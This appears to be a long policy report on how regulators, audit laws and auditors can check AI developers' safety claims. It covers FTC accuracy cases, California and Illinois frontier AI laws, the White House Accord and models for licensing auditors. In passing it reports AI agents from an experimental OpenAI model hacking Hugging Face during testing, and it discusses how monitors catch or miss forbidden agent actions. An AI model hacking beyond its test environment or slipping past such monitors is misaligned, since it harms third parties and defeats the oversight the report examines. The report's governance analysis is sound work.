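California has to show that a claim was likely to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can also act because the company lacked good evidence for the claim. Under the Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim about its product before making it. A claim without one is deceptive because customers assume that the company has checked.

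A company that advertises a particular kind of evidence, such as "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. Otherwise the Commission weighs six things:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of gathering evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable

A company must have evidence for a claim before making it. Evidence gathered afterwards does not satisfy this rule, although the Commission may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be. A company that claims its software is 95% accurate based on a guess has broken the rule, even if it later finds that the figure is correct.

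The claim that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" shows how the rule might apply to a safety claim. OpenAI had its Codex simulation and other tests when it released the model, so the Commission would ask whether experts would accept them as sufficient for so broad a statement. A narrower claim, such as "fewer serious flags in our replay of past coding tasks", would need less evidence. The Commission would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which SB 53's ban does not require. This is easy to show for a claim about the accuracy of a product customers buy, but harder for one about how a company supervises its internal experiments.

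### Two claims about accuracy

The Commission has applied the rule to small AI companies whose claims were much easier to measure. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, and Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

| | IntelliVision | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Among the most accurate products on the market, with no gender or racial bias, and trained on millions of faces | 98% accurate, and trained on a wide range of texts |
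| What the FTC alleged | Not among the top 100 algorithms in a government test. Error rates differed between groups. Training images showed about 100,000 different people | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. The model behind it had been trained for academic writing |
| Proposed order | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Final order | January 2025 | August 2025 |

IntelliVision had started with images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variations of them. This may produce millions of pictures, but it adds no new people, and a system needs images of many different people to learn how faces differ. The government test came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compares facial recognition algorithms from many companies. An outsider could therefore have checked the accuracy claim without IntelliVision's help, but would almost certainly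 have had to get the number of different people in the training images from the company.

Workado's 98% accuracy figure may have been fair for some narrower task, since a detector trained on academic papers can do well on academic papers. But Workado's customers wanted to check blog posts and marketing copy, where the tool did little better than chance on an even mix of human and AI texts. Developers often make a similar mistake with safety tests when they measure a model in one setting and make a claim about another.

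Both companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested the Commission's evidence. IntelliVision may now make claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to being fooled by a photograph only if it has competent and reliable testing when it makes them. It must keep records of the test dates, methods and results, and the number of images and people used. Workado also needs adequate evidence before making claims about how well its tool works. It had to keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement, and report to the Commission on its compliance one year after the order and in each of the following three years. A company that breaks such an order faces a fine of about $53,000 per violation, as of 2025.

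The orders turn a single investigation into something closer to staged verification. The Commission can ask for the test file behind any new claim, though it doesn't approve each one. The company can no longer argue that it didn't know what records to keep.

The final steps took only about six weeks for IntelliVision and four months for Workado, but the whole process took longer. The NIST results that the Commission cited against IntelliVision dated from December 2023, more than a year before the final order, and the company had been selling its software before then. The public record gives a firm date for Workado's settlement but not for the first appearance of its 98% figure, so four months is only a minimum for the whole process. People whose writing the tool wrongly labeled as AI-generated during that time got nothing from the order.

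### The Commission's 2026 inquiry

The Commission has since turned to the largest developers. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The confirmation was not a finding against any company. The Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony in such an investigation, and can close it without charges.

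How far the Commission will go depends partly on politics. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned fake reviews, not accuracy claims. Still, a company may take the evidence rule less seriously if it expects the next Commission to cancel an order.

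### What a subpoena can reach

When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the period, selected the first transcripts and could redact the report. A regulator can ask about any period and any model within the scope of its investigation. It can question employees under oath, including those the company would not put on an approved list. It can also demand the emails in which managers discussed a warning, earlier drafts of a public statement, and the list of incidents from which the company chose its published examples. These records matter most for claims about safeguards and frameworks, because they can show what the company knew when it made them.

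These powers are limited. Communications with lawyers usually stay private, and companies can dispute demands they consider too broad. If a company does not hand over documents, the attorney general must ask a court to order it to, which takes time. California served its subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and says that by mid-November OpenAI had produced little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company." OpenAI says it has cooperated.

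METR, by contrast, published its findings within a month of agreeing on its questions with OpenAI. OpenAI had reasons to help, including the hope of a credible outside account, while a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to let its lawyers check every page first. Regulators may also lack people who can interpret the records they receive. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces a joint demand by 15 states and describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model behind the attack, although OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. An office that confuses an internal test with a release could ask for the wrong records.

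A regulator could combine the two methods by obtaining the complete set of transcripts and hiring evaluators to analyse it. The company then could not choose which transcripts the evaluators saw, and the state would not need to employ its own specialists in model behaviour.

### Harm before a case ends

California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a case of this size, but resolving the case could take much longer. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in 2016, won at trial in 2020 and kept most of the penalty on appeal in 2022. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its leading model within months, so a judgment on a similar schedule would concern systems that OpenAI had retired long ago. To be useful, an order would have to cover the company's practices, such as how it isolates and monitors tests.

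OpenAI can also continue training while the case proceeds. According to Headwaters Wire, California says the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, more than six weeks before the state sued. A judge can order temporary restrictions before trial if the state asks for them and makes a strong enough case.

The delay is tolerable when the harm is small or reversible. Workado's customers could stop using the tool once they learned about its accuracy. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do damage that a fine could not repair, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims. Enforcement can still deter false claims about such risks, particularly if executives expect a regulator to read their emails. But it gives the state no chance to stop a release based on an honest mistake, and SB 53 exempts honest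 mistakes from its ban on misleading statements.

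## Illinois: a law requiring yearly audits of large AI developers

California can punish a false safety claim, but someone has to notice first that it is false. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a routine check by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California and New York have similar laws but require no audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's bill once required them, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the provision was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence.

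### Which companies the law covers and what they publish

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, has the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places most duties on "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

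From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics and comply with it. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish material changes. The topics and these two duties closely follow SB 53.

The developer must also publish a report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. A system card can serve as this report. The Act sets no later start date for these reports, so they appear to be due from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

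Each company decides when a model counts as "substantially modified", because the Act only requires the company to describe its method in the framework. A company with a narrow definition could loosen a filter or add a tool without publishing anything new.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

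### How the audit works

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company with a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April. It would get no grace period for its framework.

The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The audit does not cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or the whistleblower protections, which are in other sections, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act. An auditor would still look at how the company handles incidents, because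 the framework must cover that, but could find a company fully compliant even if it had reported an incident a week late.

The developer must provide all "materials" the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions resemble those Homewood and colleagues proposed for compliance reviews. The Act gives auditors no express right to interview staff or run tests on a model. An auditor who wanted to do either would have to persuade the developer that the audit requires it.

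Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with such specialists could therefore qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would presumably count, but it is less clear whether earning most of one's income from the developer would. The Act also never requires a developer to change auditors.

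In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied and, if there are material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the methods and the information reviewed, list everyone who took part and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. The developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. These limits are stricter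 than those in METR's 2026 studies at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the companies could remove almost anything non-public. However, "trade secrets" may still cover much of what an auditor finds. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

Officials may request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials obtain them, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might do so, perhaps through a lawsuit. Because the redaction rules are part of Section 10, the auditor must check whether the company's redactions to its other documents were necessary. Nobody outside the company has to check its redactions to the audit report until the next year's audit.

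### What the auditor judges

Compliance and internal controls are separate questions. Suppose a framework requires a test for knowledge of biological weapons and a named safety officer's signature before every release. The auditor judges compliance by looking for the test results and the signature, and judges the controls by finding out whether the release system would have blocked an unsigned model and whether the officer really has the power to delay a launch. A company whose officer signs everything would comply with its framework but have weak controls. The findings on controls are more useful for predicting compliance in the coming year, because they show whether the company's procedures ensured its past compliance or it was just lucky.

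Neither judgement establishes that a model is safe. If the framework sets its danger threshold too high, the company can pass the test, get the signature and release a dangerous model in full compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" because it does not evaluate what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate.

The law firm Cooley expects audits to go further and require developers to show that their safeguards work. The law's text mostly supports the narrower reading. But Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and checking compliance with this ban is the closest the audit comes to testing a safety claim. If a company called a model's risk low after the model failed the company's own safety test, the auditor should report that as a deviation, unless the company made the statement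 reasonably and in good faith.

The Act also doesn't specify how much evidence an auditor needs to conclude that a developer "substantially complied." One auditor might trace hundreds of records while another relies mainly on the company's policies, yet their public summaries could look the same. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposed the bill, worries that people will see a "seal of approval" for something auditors didn't examine the way they imagine, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

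### A model released in March 2028

The Illinois law requires large developers to "annually retain" an auditor, but it doesn't set a date for hiring one, a deadline for the auditor's report or a period that the audit must cover. If a company that already qualifies as a large developer releases a model in March 2028, the public can read its framework and release report that day, but no auditor needs to have seen either.

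The table assumes that an audit takes six months and that the company releases a substantially modified version every three months, starting in June.

| Auditor starts | Age of the March claims when the auditor can first examine them | Report public by | Later versions released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2028 | New | End of July 2028 | 1 |
| Early July 2028 | About 4 months | End of January 2029 | 3 |
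| Early December 2028 | About 9 months | End of June 2029 | 5 |

The March claims could go unchecked for even longer if the audit were short. If the auditor started in January and finished in February, nobody would have to examine the March release until the 2029 audit. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) cites Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours regulation, as saying that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would double more than three times between the March release and the end of June 2029.

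A new version requires a new release report but not a new audit. The law therefore includes the yearly review that the AAL proposal calls for, but not the reviews after each release or the expiry of old findings. The state agency must deliver its first yearly report, including any recommended changes to the Act, by 1 January 2029. An audit that began in July or December 2028 would probably come too late to inform that report.

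### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include skipping the audit, not publishing a required document, making a banned statement, not reporting an incident as required and not following the company's own framework. A company that fails to file its ownership and contact details with the agency can also face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

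For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. A $3 million fine is 0.6%, or a little more than two days' worth. These percentages are smaller for the biggest developers. The AAL proposal estimates that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than a thorough audit would have cost. As in California, the total penalty will depend largely on how courts count violations.

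The published findings may worry companies more than the fines. Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to write a framework that is easy to comply with.

### Are there enough auditors?

Trade groups argued that Illinois was requiring audits that nobody could yet perform. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) wrote to the governor for the trade group NetChoice that companies cannot follow "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier model safety because none exist. She asked him to strike the audit clause if he would not veto the whole bill. CCIA (2026), in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, urged Illinois to first study whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would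 apply, as Virginia is doing.

Some legislators had similar doubts. In a committee hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Schweikert reports that amendments the following week clarified who may audit and what an audit should include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those who suggested changes, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Curran became a co-sponsor on 27 May, the day the House passed the bill 110 to 0.

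Supporters reply that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing skills and methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that auditors can check a company against its own framework even while experts disagree about how to measure safety. This argument works for simple promises, since an experienced compliance auditor can find out whether a test took place and who approved the result. It is less convincing for internal controls that depend on technology. An auditor may have to judge whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving agents, and METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI studying only that question.

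Demand may attract bad auditors as well as good ones, and the Act does not require the state to approve auditors or write standards for them. The NYU centre suggests that the agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises companies to identify auditors before 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit. A few trials in 2027 would give both sides better evidence about what auditors can do.

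Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups, objected that audits are expensive for small companies. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most of them for now, but he argues that successful AI companies will soon commonly reach it.

### Federal law and the courts

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden SB 315, and no lawsuit against it appears to have been reported. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws, and in a December 2025 executive order Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them. The department first intervened in a case against a state AI law in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April over rules on discrimination by AI systems, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC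 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The case therefore gives little guidance on how courts would treat the Illinois law.

In Congress, the main threat to the audits was the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced 17 days after Pritzker signed SB 315. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. It was unclear whether an audit requirement signed into law in July 2026 but starting in 2028 would count as new. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Illinois audits would probably survive that revision, but Trahan had not released the full text.

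Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's plans for AI are still unclear. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, two of the three speakers doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

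If Congress acts, developers may be able to satisfy SB 315 by following federal rules. The state agency can accept those rules only if they require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House Accord provides for companies to use external auditors, but it almost certainly would not qualify because it is voluntary.

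## Who may audit when no single body licenses auditors

Illinois sets some conditions for auditors of large AI developers but doesn't approve the auditors. Most other promises of outside checks come with even fewer conditions. The best-known of these promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company commits to working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator".

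### What the Accord commits companies to

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the Accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

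None of the four layers specifies qualifications for the outsider. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may assess, but the Accord's wording supports her point.

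There is no common testing method either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards, but those meetings may be slow to produce any. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

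The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. A company could therefore keep its promise without telling the public what the auditor found, or even who the auditor was.

The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company designs a monitor to read one in every 20 agent sessions and the monitor does so, the auditor can report that it works as intended, even though nobody reads the other 19.

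Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. However, if a company tells customers it has kept the Accord, a regulator might be able to test that compliance claim under consumer law.

### Who would admit auditors, and who could remove them

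Several other arrangements would take at least part of this decision away from the developer:

| Arrangement | Who admits auditors | Who sets the criteria | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company, by hiring them | The companies | Each company |
| California's AB 1405 | A state agency, by registration | The legislature and the agency | The agency |
| California's SB 813 | The same agency, by designation | The agency, after consulting others | The agency |
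| Fathom's proposal | Government, by licence | Government | Government |
| Industry body like FINRA | The body, which does the testing | The body, under a regulator | The body |
| Overseer like the PCAOB | The overseer, by registration | The overseer, under a regulator | The overseer |
| UK roadmap | Nobody yet | A consortium convened by the government | Nobody yet |

California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an auditor who checks a company's controls under SB 53 would have to register, but a laboratory that only measures a model's hacking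 ability probably would not.

Registration resembles a licence in that a covered audit would be unlawful without it. But the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes auditors supplying information and paying a fee, and mentions no test of competence. A buyer could use the registry to identify an auditor and find out where to complain, but could not assume that the auditor is competent.

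A registered auditor must give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or seek a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law mentions no waiting period. Anyone may report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate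 Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

SB 813 also requires the agency to judge auditors' competence. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation that take account of false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its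 findings about any particular model.

Developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A 2025 version of the bill offered a strong incentive to hire one. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that this version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore gain less from an audit, but a lenient auditor can also do less damage, because a favourable report does not stop a victim from suing.

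Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a stronger system, which Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as that bill's source. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private verifiers to certify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier could lose its licence if systems it had certified failed to meet the standards. A similar proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would also let the private verifier impose penalties on developers.

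### Two models from finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that nearly all US stockbrokers who deal with the public must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

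FINRA inspects brokers itself, so an AI version of it would probably do much of the testing instead of approving outside auditors. It could build a permanent expert staff and use the same tests on every company. But FINRA's power over its members depends on laws that make membership compulsory for most brokers and on a public regulator above it. If AI developers formed a voluntary body, a company that disliked a finding could leave.

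Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to supervise the auditors of public companies. Accounting firms must register with the PCAOB before they audit companies listed in the United States. The board sets auditing standards, which the SEC must approve, and it can fine firms or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

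The PCAOB's inspectors also select finished audits and read their working papers. For 2023, the board reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower. Still, these auditors were registered firms working under detailed standards, and their clients could not have seen the weaknesses from the signed opinions. An AI overseer with similar powers could tell buyers which auditors do inadequate work, but it would need written standards to inspect against, and frontier AI has few so far.

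The British government reached a similar conclusion about timing in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It favoured building a profession first and eventually certifying or registering the people in it. It planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information they should receive. Accrediting firms, as older industries do with certifiers, would come later because it depends on agreed standards. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This approach is slow and leaves buyers without a list of qualified auditors for now, but it avoids giving official approval to methods that nobody has shown to work.

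### Judging the report without a licence

Even a good licence is evidence only about the auditor. Much of a report's reliability depends on the particular audit, and readers can judge some of that themselves.

A reasonable first check is whether the test fits the claim. A test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is poor evidence about whether an internal coding agent stays inside its test environment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An audit report should therefore state what counted as a failure and which version of the system the auditor tested.

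An auditor's access limits what they can find. If the auditor would have seen the same thing had the developer's claim been false, a favourable report adds no evidence for the claim, however carefully the auditor worked.

A result is reproducible if another evaluator with the same material would get the same result. Publishing every test question would make results easy to reproduce, but developers could then train their models on the questions. An evaluator can instead keep the questions private and let a second evaluator rerun the test in confidence. If the second evaluator gets the same result, it matters less whether the first had a conflict of interest.

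Independence matters most for judgements that nobody can repeat. Readers should find out who paid for the audit, who chose its scope, who could block publication, and whether the auditor had worked on the system before. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped design. Its report might be right, but the firm could not fault the controls without criticising its own work.

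An auditor who lists missing records and explains how redactions affect the conclusion makes a report easier to use, but the evidence is still missing. An auditor's track record also helps readers judge a report. For instance, METR's criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report is some evidence that METR will publish findings a developer dislikes. New evaluators have no such track record, so readers should give more weight to whether others can repeat their work.

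Adding up scores for these qualities would be a mistake because a high score on one can hide a failure on another. For example, a fully independent evaluator who tested last year's model has produced almost no evidence about this year's.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, addresses several of these questions by setting conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Its disclosures let readers compare the conditions of different evaluations. However, the standard cannot make a developer give evaluators enough time, as SecureBio's shortened test of Astra showed, and readers depend largely on the evaluator's own statement that it followed the standard.

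### When a company refuses access

When a client withholds evidence, international auditing standards require the financial auditor to ask managers to release it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance directly.

If the gap remains and any undetected errors could be material but would affect only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which states that the accounts are sound except for possible errors in that part. When the errors could be both material and widespread, the auditor resigns if that is practical and legal, and otherwise issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, which states that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The auditor gives an *adverse opinion* when the evidence is sufficient and shows that the accounts are seriously wrong.

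In the United States, the SEC generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion on them. Managers who deny their auditor access can therefore leave the company unable to meet its legal duty to file accounts.

AI evaluators sometimes reach conclusions that resemble an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, as Apollo did about Astra's alignment. But developers face no consequence comparable to what a disclaimer brings in auditing. OpenAI still released Astra, and it released GPT-5.5 even though the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify that model's final safeguards.

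An AI auditor could use the same steps. If managers refused a request, the auditor could report it to the board committees in the White House Accord. If a company withheld its monitoring logs, the auditor might plant forbidden actions and see whether anyone responded. If that was also impossible, the auditor should leave the monitor out of any favourable conclusion and name the refusal in the report. Buyers could give refusals a consequence by stating in their contracts that a disclaimer does not count as a completed audit.

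### Two reports that disagree

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of forbidden actions by its coding agent. Two outsiders examine the claim in the first half of 2029:

| | Registered firm | Unregistered laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Policies and alert records, January to June | The agent, the monitor and its code, three weeks in May |
| Work | Traced 60 alerts to see whether staff reviewed them on time | Made the agent attempt 200 forbidden actions |
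| Finding | Staff reviewed all 60, so the monitoring "operated effectively" | The monitor missed 38 of 200, or 19% |
| Main limit | Never tested the monitor | The developer redacted the descriptions of the 200 actions |
| Money | A fee from the developer | A charitable grant, plus free computing from the developer |

The two findings are compatible. A monitor creates no alert when it misses an action, so the firm's 60 records would look just as tidy if the monitor caught only half of all forbidden actions. The firm has good evidence that staff respond to alerts, but almost none about the 95% claim.

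In the laboratory's direct test of the claim, the monitor missed 38 of 200 actions. At a 95% catch rate it would miss about 10, and it would almost never miss 38 by chance. The remaining doubt is whether the 200 actions were a fair sample of what the agent would do in practice, and the redactions hide the information needed to settle that. If 100 of them were unusually subtle and accounted for all 38 misses, the monitor caught every ordinary action, and the claim could still be true in normal use.

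A regulator with a subpoena can get the unredacted list. It could have a second team sort the actions into ordinary and subtle ones and rerun a random sample of each on the current version. It could also ask what evidence the developer had for the 95% figure when first publishing it. The firm's report wouldn't count. Registration lets the regulator discipline the firm if the firm's signed statement was false. If the laboratory's work also counted as a covered audit, the laboratory may have broken AB 1405 by doing it unregistered, though a penalty for that would not change how many actions the monitor missed.

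A buyer can't demand the list and may have to decide within weeks. Suppose the agent would attempt ten forbidden actions a year on the buyer's systems. At the claimed rate, one would get past the monitor every two years, and at the laboratory's rate, almost two would every year. A buyer that uses the agent to draft documents could probably accept either rate. A buyer whose agent can transfer money should plan for the higher rate and remove that permission until an evaluator it trusts has seen the list. The firm's report is still useful to this buyer because it shows that somebody will probably respond when the monitor raises an alert.

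### Who pays evaluators, and whom they know

Developers, charities and governments all pay for outside checks, and each source of money has drawbacks. METR takes no funding from frontier developers, though it accepts free API credits, as it did from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. At the AAL proposal's prices, that would buy between 28 and 56 of the most basic audits, or at most 17 at the next level. The British government gave the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and this funding makes the institute independent of developers and donors but not of ministers.

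Commercial evaluators usually depend on fees. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the consultancy Booz Allen, says that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but Booz Allen sells evaluations to clients and gains when buyers distrust the existing ones.

Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have objected to ties between some evaluators and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.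 A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that developers' former staff are well suited to test models. The point about expertise is fair, since a rule excluding everyone with a connection to a developer could leave few people able to do the work. Disclosing connections is a reasonable minimum, and an evaluator can also keep anyone who has one off the relevant project. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models would supply plenty of expertise, but each reviewer would have a commercial reason to find fault with a rival.

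### Whether auditors should compete for clients

Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, argues that licensed verifiers could "insulate the facts" about AI safety from political decisions about what to do with them. Supporters of competition expect rival verifiers to develop better tests, because better methods could win them more clients. Specialists may also be able to revise tests faster than a government agency can revise rules, which matters when leading models are out of date within months.

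Scholl thinks competition would reward AI verifiers for speed and low prices, and he expects them to do only the minimum that the government requires. He compares them to credit rating agencies, which banks paid to grade packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency would not give a package the top grade, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while an agency that was too strict would have lost business immediately.

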